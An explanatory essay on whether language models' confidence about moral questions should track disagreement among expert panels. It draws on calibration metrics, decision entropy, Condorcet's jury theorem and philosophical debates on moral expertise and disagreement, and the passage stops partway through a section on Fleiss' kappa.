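# Whether language models' confidence on moral questions tracks agreement among experts

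## What is being tested, and the ideas needed to follow it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer moral questions as readily as questions about chemistry or tax. A model asked how sure it is will usually give a number, called its stated confidence. In chemistry, researchers can check these numbers against an answer key, but many moral questions have no key because informed and careful people answer them differently. For these questions, researchers can instead test whether the model's confidence is lower where experts disagree more.

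In an invented case, a woman is dying of cancer and does not know it. Her children ask the doctor not to tell her because they believe the news would take away what peace she has left. An expert panel of 25 people, chosen for their relevant knowledge, considers the request. The panel includes physicians, ethics consultants and moral philosophers, and each member judges separately. Fifteen would tell her and ten would not. The doctor also asks a language model, which answers that the woman should be told and gives its confidence as 90%.

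Doctors do face this situation. In *Delivering serious news in palliative care and its relationship with moral distress*, Casellas, Guirro and Perini (2026) interviewed 18 Brazilian physicians, who most often described moral conflicts in which a family stood between doctor and patient. In China, the family usually decides whether a patient learns of her cancer, according to *Family Disclosure of a Cancer Diagnosis to Patients*. Under the American Medical Association's code of ethics, by contrast, keeping information from a patient without her knowledge or consent is "ethically unacceptable" outside emergencies (*Withholding Information from Patients*, 2022).

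The 90% figure looks too high, because ten of the 25 experts take the other side. A defender of the figure could reply that the AMA's rule is clear and the ten are mistaken. The two sides can't resolve this until they agree on what the 90% is a percentage of.

The answer matters in practice because people ask chatbots moral questions. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that people sought advice on what to do in their own lives in roughly 6% of a sample of 1 million conversations with Claude, the company's model. Ethics was one of the smaller categories, but moral questions can easily be classified under other topics. For example, a moral question about a dying parent might be counted under health or relationships. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask* (Zheng, Law and colleagues, 2026) studied moral advice specifically and found that, among 695 American participants,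 those who were more religious were more open to seeking it from a chatbot.

### Calibration where an answer key exists

On factual questions, a model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80 should be right. The model is overconfident if only 65 are right and underconfident if 95 are.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers, so it can't be judged from a single one. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always reports 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Similarly, one wrong answer given at 90% confidence doesn't show that a model is poorly calibrated, because a well-calibrated model should get about one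 in ten such answers wrong.

Researchers mostly use two scores. To get the expected calibration error (ECE), they sort the answers into bins by confidence and find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers. The ECE is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence, as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better on both.

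Suppose a model answers 100 factual questions. It gives 60 of the answers at 90% confidence and gets 48 of them right, which is 80%. It gives the other 40 at 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60%. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.10 in the first group and not at all in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. For the Brier score, each right answer at 90% adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Right and wrong answers at 60% add 0.16 and 0.36. The score is the average over all 100 answers, which is 0.198.

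If the model instead reports 80% where it reported 90%, and nothing else changes, the ECE drops to zero. The Brier score drops only to 0.192, because most of it came from the model's limited knowledge and very little from misreported confidence. That makes the Brier score harder to interpret, but unlike ECE, it is a proper scoring rule. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains that this means a model gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it really assigns to being right.

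A model can also have a perfect ECE when its confidence is uninformative. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Just Ask for Calibration* that a system that guesses at random between two options and reports 50% each time has a perfect ECE. Its Brier score is 0.25. A model that is right 80% of the time and always reports 80% also has a perfect ECE, but a better Brier score of 0.16. ECE also depends on where the researcher sets the edges of the bins, and it doesn't show whether the model was too sure or not sure enough. ffrench-Constant and colleagues therefore also report a signed figure, average confidence minus the share of right answers. In the example above, that is 0.78 − 0.72, or 6 points of overconfidence.

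Both scores need somebody to mark each answer right or wrong. Fifteen of the 25 experts would mark "tell her" right and ten would mark it wrong, so the ordinary scores don't work on contested questions like this one.

### What "90% sure" could mean

Depending on how one reads it, the model's 90% is too high, too low, or impossible to judge from the vote.

The doctor will probably take the model's 0.9 as a claim about what is right. On this reading, the model reports a credence, or degree of belief between 0 and 1, of 0.9 that the woman ought to be told. The figure is too high if the reasons for telling her do not support that much confidence. The fifteen-to-ten vote cannot show this by itself, since either side may be right. Whether a split among experts should lower anyone's credence depends on whether their agreement is evidence of moral truth, which philosophers dispute. This reading also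 assumes that there is a correct answer. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) study how people and models choose between two patients for one donor organ, and they hold that such decisions often have no single objectively correct answer.

The woman's daughter, reading the same reply over the doctor's shoulder, may take it to mean that nine out of ten experts would agree. That reading can be checked against the panel. Its split suggests a 60% chance that a qualified person would agree, so 90% is 30 points too high. A panel of twenty-five is small, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If nine in ten qualified people favoured telling the woman, a random draw of 25 would include ten or more dissenters less than once in ten thousand tries. A user who wants this second kind of figure can also ask for a predicted split, which is the model's estimate of how a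 named group would divide.

Confidence can also mean the chance that the model would give the same answer again. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can bring different answers. In repeated sampling, a researcher asks one model the same question many times and counts the replies. Suppose "tell her" comes back 99 times out of 100. Then 90% was too low as a forecast of the model's next answer. This consistency is very weak evidence about the ethics of the case, because a model can repeat a wrong answer, just as a calculator with a faulty chip can return the same wrong sum every time.

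A model's reply seldom makes clear which of these meanings applies, and most readers will not think to ask. An expert panel can directly check the daughter's meaning, but using the panel to check the doctor's requires a further argument about how much weight expert agreement deserves.

### Doubt, disagreement and missing facts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* defines moral uncertainty as uncertainty about fundamental moral principles, as opposed to uncertainty about facts that matter morally. A single person can have it. For example, an ethicist is morally uncertain if she wavers between the view that patients always have a claim to the truth and the view that a doctor should do whatever leaves the patient better off, whatever her colleagues think. Moral uncertainty is therefore different from disagreement, which takes at least two people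 and can occur even when all of them are certain of their views.

Agreement among experts doesn't show how confident each expert is. On a panel of 25, every member could be certain, with 15 believing that the woman should be told and 10 that she should not. On another panel of 25, every member could be only 60% confident that she should be told. If each had to pick an answer, all 25 would pick telling her. The votes would show a deep split on the first panel and full consensus on the second, even though only the second panel's members have any doubt.

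*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) measures the two separately for this reason. Controversy is the share of verdicts on the minority side, from 0 for full consensus to 0.5 for an even split. Group certainty is how confidently each side expresses its view. The panel of 25 has a controversy of 0.4, but its certainty is unknown because the members only voted. If a model that sounds less sure on split questions is responding to anything about people, it is therefore responding to the division between them, which may be a poor guide to how hesitant each of them feels.

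Uncertainty about values is also different from uncertainty about facts. The encyclopedia's entry discusses a well-known example in which a physician, Jill, can give her patient one of three drugs for a skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without fully curing it. Of drugs B and C, one is a complete cure and the other will kill him, and she cannot find out which. Jill knows that she wants her patient to be well, and is uncertain only about which drug would cure him.

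Some of the split over the dying woman may be of Jill's kind, because the case doesn't say whether the woman wants to know. Panellists who vote for silence may be assuming that she shares her children's outlook, and those who vote for telling her may be assuming that she does not. *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma*, which deals with an aggressive brain cancer, recommends that the doctor ask the patient whether she would rather receive the information herself or leave it to her family. If she prefers to leave it to them, even the AMA would have the doctor honour her request, provided that it is genuine, and several of the fifteen who voted for telling her might change their votes. Some of the ten who voted for silence might change theirs if she says she wants the truth. Any disagreement that remains once everyone has the same facts is over values, because it concerns how much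 a family's wish to protect her should count against her claim to be told.

One problem with a flat "90% sure" may therefore be that it was given before anyone asked what the patient wants. A careful adviser could start at 60%, learn the answer, and end well above 90% without changing any moral view.

### Putting a number on a split

To compare confidence with agreement over many questions, researchers need one figure for how divided each panel is. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, use decision entropy. If a share *p* of the panel chooses one of two options, the decision entropy in bits is

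H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

The entropy of the panel's votes is 0 bits when all 25 panellists give the same answer and 1 bit when they split evenly. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so the entropy measures how much one learns, on average, from hearing the vote of a panellist picked at random.

For the split over the dying woman, *p* is 0.6. The formula gives 0.6 × 0.737 + 0.4 × 1.322, which is 0.442 + 0.529, or 0.97 bits. Other splits of a panel of 25 give the following values.

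| Panel split | Share in the majority | Decision entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 24 to 1 | 96% | 0.24 |
| 20 to 5 | 80% | 0.72 |
| 15 to 10 | 60% | 0.97 |
| 13 to 12 | 52% | 1.00 (rounded) |

Entropy rises steeply with the first few dissenters, then levels off as the vote nears a tie. The first dissenter adds 0.24 bits, about as much as the sixth to the tenth combined. One careless or eccentric panellist can therefore make a settled question look noticeably less settled, while a 15 to 10 majority scores almost the same as a tie. Entropy also doesn't show which side won. A 24 to 1 vote scores 0.24 whether the majority favours telling or silence, so a researcher has to record the majority's verdict alongside the entropy. Otherwise, a model that is very sure of the lone dissenter's answer will seem to track expert agreement.

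Chandak and colleagues apply the same formula to a panel's answers and to one model's repeated answers to the same question. If the doctor's model answers "tell her" ten times out of ten, its decision entropy is 0, compared with 0.97 for the panel on that question.

The test is whether a model's stated confidence goes down as the panel's entropy goes up, across many questions. A model can pass this test and still mislead. If it gave 95% on a question that split the panel 24 to 1 and 90% on the question about the dying woman, its confidence would have moved in the right direction, but by only 5 points, while the panel's majority shrank by 36 points.

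## Deciding what expert agreement can stand for

Whether a model's confidence responds enough to expert disagreement depends on how researchers use the panel. If confidence should match the size of the majority, a model whose confidence falls by 5 points while the majority falls by 36 looks far too insensitive. Under other uses of the panel, a 5-point fall may be about right or even too large.

They can treat the panel split itself as the target. The model's confidence should then equal the share of qualified people who would agree with its answer, which is how the daughter read the 90%. For the question about her mother, that share is about 60%. Alternatively, they can treat the votes as evidence of which answer is correct, much as a doctor might treat 25 separate readings of one scan. The model's confidence should then equal the credence that the votes support, which can be far from 60%.

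The target is useful because some people reconsider their judgments when they learn how others are split. Chen and colleagues asked 2,159 people to judge everyday dilemmas from the forum Reddit, then showed some of them how the forum's users had voted. Participants who saw the votes switched sides or became less confident in 15.9% of their subsequent judgments, compared with 5.3% in a control group that saw no votes. In other cases, participants became more confident. The voters were not experts, and participants saw none of their arguments. If a model overstates agreement, some of its users will miss a reason to reconsider.

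### From votes to a credence

Suppose the doctor begins with no leaning, so that telling and silence each have a 50% chance of being right. Suppose also that each expert has a 60% chance of picking the right answer and that they judge independently. If telling is right, the probability of these votes is 0.6¹⁵ × 0.4¹⁰. If silence is right, it is 0.4¹⁵ × 0.6¹⁰. Dividing one by the other leaves

(0.6 / 0.4)¹⁵⁻¹⁰ = 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6

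The odds in favour of telling are 7.6 to 1, which is a credence of 7.6 / 8.6, or about 0.88. The model's 90% is 30 points too high as a report of the split but only 2 points too high as a credence. If each expert is right 70% of the time, the credence is about 0.99, and 90% is too low.

This calculation depends only on the margin. In a vote of 15 to 10 for telling over silence, ten votes on each side cancel, leaving a margin of five. Votes of 5 to 0 and 505 to 500 have the same margin, so they support the same credence, even though the three votes show very different levels of agreement among experts.

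| Panel split | Share in the majority | Credence if each expert is right 55% of the time | Credence at 60% | Credence at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 to 12 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 15 to 10 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 20 to 5 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.998 | above 0.999 |
| 24 to 1 | 0.96 | 0.99 | above 0.999 | above 0.999 |

If experts are right 70% of the time, confidence should fall by only about 1 point between a 24 to 1 vote and a 15 to 10 vote, so the model's 5-point fall was too large. If they are right 55% of the time, confidence should fall by 26 points.

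The vote is also some evidence of how reliable the experts are. If each were right 90% of the time, independent experts would almost never split as evenly as 15 to 10. A doctor who knows only that their reliability is between 50% and 100%, and who initially treats every value in that range as equally likely, should end with a credence of about 0.84 that the majority is right.

This reasoning is close to the jury theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem concerns an odd number of people, at least three, who vote independently between two options, one of which is correct. If each has the same chance, above one half, of being right, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance approaches certainty as the group grows. With members who are right 60% of the time, a majority of 25 is right about 85% of the time and a majority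 of 101 about 98%. (The 85% applies before the votes are counted, and the 0.88 applies once the count is known to be 15 to 10.) If members are right less than half the time, the majority is less likely to be right than any single member, and its chance approaches zero as the group grows. At 40% each, a majority of 25 is right about 15% of the time.

On moral questions, people can challenge all of these assumptions. Independence is the easiest to doubt, because the panellists may have read the same textbooks and trained under the same teachers. If the 25 belong to five schools of thought with five members each, and everyone votes with their school, the 15 to 10 vote is a vote of three schools to two, and the credence drops from 0.88 to 0.60.

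Real dependence is usually weaker than that, but even a little greatly weakens the evidence from agreement. A rough rule from survey statistics is to divide the number of voters, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the average correlation between two voters' errors. With a correlation of 0.1, the 25 experts count for about seven independent ones, and the credence falls to roughly 0.64.

### Whether there are moral experts

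The theorem also requires voters to be right more often than not. For part of the twentieth century, leading British philosophers denied that their training gave them any authority on moral questions. A. J. Ayer thought it silly for a philosopher to pose as a champion of virtue, and C. D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers had no special information about right and wrong. Singer (1972) disputed this view in *Moral Experts*.

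Gilbert Ryle, one of Singer's opponents, argued that knowing right from wrong is mostly a matter of caring about it. He thought nobody could forget the difference the way they forget a date, so an honest man isn't an expert in anything. Singer replied that honesty is often simple but conflicts between values are not. Someone accidentally overpaid by a rich man could point out the mistake, or keep quiet and send the extra money to famine victims. To choose well, a person has to gather facts, decide which ones matter, combine them with a moral position and watch for bias. Someone deciding whether to eat meat, for example, needs to know how farmers raise animals and has to allow for how much they like meat. Singer therefore expected people who know moral concepts and arguments and have time to think to reach sound conclusions more often than people who don't.

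Singer's conclusion is plausible, but it only compares experts with other people, whereas the theorem requires experts to be right more than half the time. If experts were right 45% of the time and the public 40%, the experts would do better, but the majority of a large panel of them would still usually be wrong.

In a later lecture, *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, Singer (2015) described much of his own work as showing that common moral beliefs are inconsistent. Most people think it seriously wrong to let a child drown in a pond to save an expensive pair of shoes, but they don't condemn those who fail to save distant children at a similar cost. Singer acknowledged that people could also restore consistency by deciding that it is fine to let the child drown. Philosophical skill can therefore remove contradictions without settling which belief to give up, so the panel's fifteen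 and ten may all hold consistent views.

The philosopher Lohmar notes that disagreement among people who have thought hard about ethics is a common reason for doubting that moral experts exist. In *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008), McGrath uses moral disagreement to argue that many of our moral beliefs don't amount to knowledge because they are controversial. A belief is controversial in her sense if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are. Her argument assumes that people have no independent way to identify moral experts. Anyone can check a forecaster's predictions against the weather, but there is no comparable record for checking an ethics consultant's verdicts.

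King (2011), in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, replied that McGrath had not adequately supported her key premise and that it was probably false. In response, McGrath granted that people in the past may sometimes have had reason to trust one side of a moral dispute over the other, but denied that anyone does now. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, offered present-day counterexamples, arguing that supporters of marriage equality and gender equality can reasonably think their opponents are more likely to be wrong.

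Even if Sherman is right about those issues, McGrath's point about checking is still a serious problem for anyone who treats votes as evidence. The 0.88 depended on an assumed reliability of 60%, and no one can measure reliability without an answer key, which contested questions lack.

### How stable philosophers' judgments are

Researchers can at least test whether experts' verdicts change with things that should make no difference. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave pairs of moral dilemmas to professional philosophers, other academics and non-academics, and varied the order within each pair. In one dilemma, Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, Push, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path.

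Among philosophers, 54% rated the two acts as morally equal when they read Switch first, and 73% did when they read Push first. Among people outside universities, the figures were 53% and 68%. Philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics shifted at least as much as any other group, from 50% to 75%.

A 2015 follow-up, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, tested whether quick answers or unsettled views could explain those philosophers' responses. It included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group had to wait 15 seconds before answering and were told to think of arguments on both sides and of other ways to describe the case. Those who had to wait took about twice as long over the boxcar cases, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. The order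 also affected philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion or were experts on these problems.

The 2015 study also tested the effect of wording. In one scenario, a disease will kill 800 people. A safe programme saves 200 for certain, while a risky one has a one in four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. Among philosophers, 79% chose the risky programme when the options gave the number who would die, but only 32% did when equivalent options gave the number who would be saved. The share among the other academics fell slightly less, from 83% to 43%.

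These results are relevant to whether experts' judgments are independent, as well as whether they are reliable. Among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the boxcar cases equally when Switch came first, and 56% did so when it came second. At those rates, a panel of 25 specialists would vote about 18 to 7 against treating the cases alike if Switch came first, and 14 to 11 in favour if it came second. If every panellist reads the cases in the same order, the order biases them all in the same direction, and adding panellists won't remove the error.

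The specialists' figures come from only 99 people, and the difference between them and other philosophers could be due to chance. A person may also learn something from the first case that properly affects their view of the second, although it is hard to see what an ethics professor would learn from a boxcar problem. The 2012 study found that the order of the cases changed how many philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing them as a side effect, but Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not replicate this result in 2015.

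Expertise may reduce some errors. Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five known biases. In one scenario, a man on a pier could distract a shark from five swimmers, but a fisherman would die. Laypeople were more willing to approve when the question mentioned saving the five than when it mentioned killing the fisherman, while the wording made no significant difference to philosophers. However, the wording of the disease problem swayed both groups, and the overall gap between them was too small to rule out chance.

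None of these experiments involved a patient's diagnosis. Physicians who have often given bad news have seen how patients respond, so experience can correct their beliefs about whether the truth will take away a patient's peace. Experience helps them much less in deciding how much that peace should count against the patient's claim to be told. A panel may therefore be highly reliable on how the truth would affect the woman, while its reliability in weighing her peace against her claim to be told may be unknown.

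### How a confident adviser should respond to dissent

Suppose an ethics consultant studies the case, reaches a credence of 0.9 that the woman should be told, and then learns of the panel's vote. She regards the panellists as her epistemic peers, meaning people who are as well informed as she is and as likely to judge correctly. Philosophers disagree about whether she should now be less sure.

On conciliatory views, she should give real weight to their opinions. In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic each work out their share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen argues that both should become much less confident, because neither has any separate reason to think that the other made the mistake. On Adam Elga's equal weight view, you should estimate, before hearing your friend's answer, how likely you would be to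 be right if the two of you disagreed, and adopt that figure if you do disagree. For true peers, it is 50%.

Conciliating with a whole panel doesn't always lower confidence. If each panellist has a credence of 0.6 in their own verdict, averaging the credences of all 25 gives only 0.52 for telling. But averaging ignores how independent opinions can reinforce each other. If the consultant instead counts herself as a twenty-sixth voter, as reliable and independent as the rest, the vote becomes 16 to 10 and the credence is 0.92, so she could go up slightly from 0.9. If the panel is really five schools of thought, the same reasoning gives her 0.69.

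A language model has a weaker claim to be counted as an extra voter, because it learned about ethics from texts by people much like the panellists. Its agreement with the fifteen panellists may add little evidence beyond their votes.

Steadfast views allow the consultant to keep her 0.9. Thomas Kelly has defended a version in which what she should believe depends on the reasons in the case. If those reasons really support 0.9, they are no weaker because ten colleagues misjudge them. But the ten could defend their own confidence in the same way. The philosopher Catherine Elgin describes another problem in *Persistent disagreement*: someone who can easily dismiss an equally qualified opponent loses a reason to re-examine the evidence and a chance to correct mistakes.

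Elga himself doubted that opponents on deep moral questions are usually peers. The ten who would keep silent may also disagree with the consultant about what families owe each other and how much independence a patient should have, so she may have thought their moral judgment worse than hers before this case came up. In that case she would not have to conciliate, but the ten could dismiss her judgment on the same grounds. McGrath's challenge applies here too, since the consultant needs some reason to trust herself that doesn't simply assume her side is right.

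Conciliation also doesn't require doubt about everything. Hardly anyone denies that pain is bad or that parents should look after their children, so there is little disagreement to take into account.

Even if a consultant with excellent reasons may ignore the ten, the doctor can't tell from "90%" alone whether the model has such reasons. A steadfast model would be far more useful to him if it gave its own credence separately from its prediction of how experts would split.

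### If there are no moral facts

The calculation of 0.88 assumed that one of the two verdicts is correct. Moral realists, who believe that some moral truths do not depend on what anyone thinks, accept this. On their view, the model's 90% can be a credence in such a truth, and the votes can be evidence for it. A 15 to 10 split does not refute realism. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, reviewed several arguments from disagreement against realism and found that some clearly fail, while others pose challenges that realists may be able to meet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, some philosophers have used disagreement to support realism.

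Relativists think a moral claim is true or false only relative to some standard. "She should be told" may be true by the American Medical Association's code and false by the standards of a community in which families decide such things. On this view, the model's 90% has no clear meaning until someone specifies the standard. If the fifteen and the ten apply different standards, all 25 could be right, and counting their votes would show only how common each standard is on the panel. If experts share a standard but disagree about what it implies, their votes could still be evidence.

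Relativism has trouble explaining why the two sides seem to contradict each other. Finlay's *Disagreement Lost and Found* compares two kinds of explanation. The sides may have conflicting attitudes about what the doctor should do, or they may really be disputing how to use a word such as "ought".

Expressivists go further and say that moral claims express attitudes, such as approval or desire, rather than beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethical Expressivism* explains the contrast through "direction of fit". A belief that doesn't match the world is at fault, whereas a person whose desire doesn't match the world has a reason to change the world.

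If moral judgments are desires, it is unclear what 90% confidence in one would be. Smith (2004), in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation* (first published in 2002), used this problem to argue against expressivism. He observed that moral judgments vary in certitude (how sure a person is), importance (how good or bad the person thinks something is) and robustness (how well the judgment survives new information). Two judgments can match in certitude but differ in importance. For example, a person may be equally sure that lying and torture are wrong but think torture is much worse (Makins 2021, *Attitudinal Ambivalence*).

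Desires seem to vary in only two relevant ways, strength and stability. Stability can account for robustness, but strength would have to account for both certitude and importance. A moderately strong desire that the woman be told could belong to someone certain that telling her is slightly better, or to someone unsure who thinks it might be enormously better. Smith concluded that moral judgments can't simply be desires.

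Expressivists have replied in several ways:

- Ridge (2003), in *Certitude, Importance and Robustness for Non-Cognitivists*, adds an ordinary belief. A person who says that the woman should be told approves of whatever a certain kind of adviser would recommend, and believes that this adviser would recommend telling her. Certitude is confidence in that belief. The proposal doesn't explain how someone could be unsure which kind of adviser to approve of, although Ridge doubts that ordinary moral thought involves such uncertainty.
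- Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argues that some forms of the theory have enough structure already. They analyse a moral judgment as one attitude directed at another, such as being in favour of blaming the doctor who stays silent. Each attitude can vary in strength, so one can stand for certitude and the other for importance.
- Makins identifies moral doubt with ambivalence. The daughter may strongly want her mother to know and also strongly want to spare her. A single scale from "for" to "against" would put her in the middle, next to someone who doesn't care, but psychologists since the 1970s have been able to measure the two sides separately.

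Ridge later changed his answer to Smith. In *Normative certitude for expressivists* (2018), he rejected another of his own theories, which had equated confidence with strength of motivation. On that theory, nothing would correspond to complete certainty, because desire has no maximum strength. Falling in love would also make a person less sure of all their moral views, because their other desires would become weaker by comparison. He now thinks that expressivists can explain confidence as many realists do, by the risks a person would take on a judgment.

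This last reply seems the most promising for language models, because researchers can study a model's choices without first deciding whether it has desires. They could check, for example, whether it still recommends telling the woman as the harm from a mistaken disclosure grows. But it is unclear what would count as winning a bet on a moral claim. Lu (2026) also warns in *Meta-ethics and AI* that theories designed for human morality may need substantial revision before they fit AI systems.

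The panel split can serve as a target for a model's confidence on all of these views, because it is a fact about people. The number of experts who would tell the woman is fifteen regardless of whether they are detecting a moral truth, applying a standard or expressing an attitude. Treating their votes as evidence of the correct verdict makes sense only if they are all trying to answer the same question and that question has an answer.

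### When the experts agreed and were wrong

Doctors have changed their minds about the question before the panel. In 1961, Donald Oken surveyed physicians at a Chicago hospital, and about 90% preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. Dennis Novack and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to physicians at another hospital in the late 1970s, and 97% preferred to tell them. If the members of a 25-person panel were independent and each right 60% of the time, a majority as large as either of these would support a credence above 0.999, in the first case that withholding the diagnosis was right and in the second that it was wrong.

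Some of the change may reflect new facts, since cancer treatment improved between the two periods. But the hundreds of physicians probably didn't reach their views independently in either period. They worked in a profession with strong customs, and most of them changed their views when those customs changed.

Expert agreement can be useful evidence without being infallible. If nine out of ten strong moral consensuses turned out to be correct, learning that experts strongly agree on a claim would be a good reason to raise confidence in it from 50% to 90%. With that track record, though, even a unanimous panel of any size could not justify 99% confidence.

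The nine-in-ten figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. People who call physicians' 1961 consensus a mistake usually rely on the consensus that replaced it, so they already treat some agreement as evidence. They may have good reasons for trusting the later view, such as what patients said they wanted, and those reasons support it more than the number of physicians who hold it.

Suppose a language model in 1961 had assigned 90% confidence to the verdict that the woman should be told. As a forecast of how many physicians would agree, that figure would have been about 80 points too high. A researcher who took the physicians' majority view as the correct answer would also have marked the verdict wrong, although nearly all the physicians in the later survey would have given it.

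## Gathering an expert panel and reading its split

The 25 experts who considered the dying woman's case come from three professions. The philosophers know the arguments about truth-telling, the ethics consultants advise hospitals on requests like the family's, and the physicians have to talk to the patients. Suppose there are nine physicians, eight consultants and eight philosophers, and that four of the physicians, five of the consultants and six of the philosophers would tell her. The vote is then 15 to 10 for telling. If the researcher had recruited 25 physicians who divided as these nine did, the vote would have been about 14 to 11 for silence.

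Researchers therefore have to decide whose agreement matters before anyone votes. If the daughter takes "90%" to mean the share of experienced doctors who would agree, the philosophers' votes don't belong in the total. Chandak and colleagues, for example, compared models with physicians alone. A researcher who mixes professions should publish each profession's votes as well as the total, although groups of eight or nine are too small to show whether the professions really differ.

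Specialists don't always differ much from their colleagues. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a 2020 survey in which 44.9% of philosophers accepted or leaned toward vegetarianism or veganism. Among specialists in normative ethics, the study of what makes acts right or wrong, the figure was 48.7%. For the case of the dying woman, the experts' country may matter more than their specialism, since in China the family usually decides whether to tell a patient she has cancer. About 80% of the philosophers invited to take the survey worked in six English-speaking countries.

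### How many experts are enough

If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen experts gives some answer, the standard error of that share is

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For 15 votes out of 25, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 25), or about 0.10. The share among all qualified people usually lies within two standard errors of the panel's share, so here it could be from about 40% to 80%, which easily includes an even division. Halving the standard error takes four times as many experts. With 100 experts who split 60 to 40, it is about 0.05 and the range is roughly 50% to 70%, with an even division at the edge of that range.

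| Panel split | Standard error | Chance of a majority at least this large if qualified people are evenly divided |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 0.22 | 100% |
| 15 to 10 | 0.10 | 42% |
| 60 to 40 | 0.05 | 6% |
| 240 to 160 | 0.02 | less than 0.01% |

Small panels also make questions look more settled than they are. If qualified people were evenly divided, the true decision entropy would be 1 bit. But one in sixteen five-person panels would be unanimous by chance, and many others would vote 4 to 1. The average entropy would be 0.83 bits for panels of five and 0.97 bits for panels of 25. A researcher who compares entropies from panels of different sizes may therefore mistake a difference in panel size for a difference in agreement.

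All of this assumes that the researcher picks experts at random. Bourget and Chalmers received more than 1,700 answers to some questions, so the standard error is about 1 percentage point. But only 23% of the 7,685 philosophers in their target group completed the survey. If the other 77% think differently, the real error could be much larger.

### Voting alone or after discussion

When panellists talk before they vote, someone can point out a fact that the others missed, but a respected colleague can also sway the others. The votes of a 25-person panel are then no longer 25 separate judgments, so they are weaker evidence. Mugu, Carr and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics*, avoided this problem by having five physicians judge 44 yes-or-no cases about patient autonomy without seeing one another's answers.

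A researcher can also ask panellists to vote alone, discuss the case and vote again. The first vote is the better check on the daughter's reading of "90%", because it shows how often an expert would agree if she asked them one at a time. The second may be better evidence of what is right, if panellists changed their votes because of the arguments rather than deference to senior colleagues. If the vote moves from 15–10 to 22–3 after a physician explains how patients usually react to such news, most of the original disagreement was probably about facts.

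### What the answer form should allow

A vote alone doesn't show how sure each panellist is. A rating from 1 ("certainly keep silent") to 7 ("certainly tell her") gives some idea, but people use scales differently, and a 5 is ambiguous. One panellist may mean that she should probably be told, and another that telling her is definitely better, but only slightly. Asking for a verdict and, separately, for the panellist's confidence in it is clearer.

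Panellists also need a way to decline the choice. Bourget and Chalmers let philosophers accept an answer, lean toward one, reject the options, or call the question unclear. Two of their questions, the trolley problem and the footbridge case, closely resemble the boxcar cases Switch and Push. PhilPeople, the website that hosts the results, breaks down the answers of those who chose neither side.

| Answer | Trolley | Footbridge |
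|---|---|---|
| Switch, or push | 63.4% | 22.0% |
| Don't switch, or don't push | 13.3% | 56.0% |
| Other | 23.4% | 22.0% |
| – Undecided | 7.7% | 8.6% |
| – There is no fact of the matter | 6.2% | 4.9% |
| – The question is too unclear | 5.1% | 4.4% |

On the trolley problem, 63% of the philosophers who answered would switch, as would about 83% of those who took a side. A model that answers "switch" with 80% confidence is therefore 17 points too high by the first figure and 3 points too low by the second. A user who wants to know how many experts would agree needs the 63% figure, because an undecided philosopher doesn't agree. The 83% figure roughly estimates what experts would say if they had to choose, assuming the undecided would divide as the others did.

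### Measuring agreement across many cases

Researchers often summarise a panel's agreement over a whole set of cases with Fleiss' kappa. It compares how often pairs of raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P* is the share of pairs who agree, averaged over the cases. *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by squaring each answer's overall share and adding the results. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

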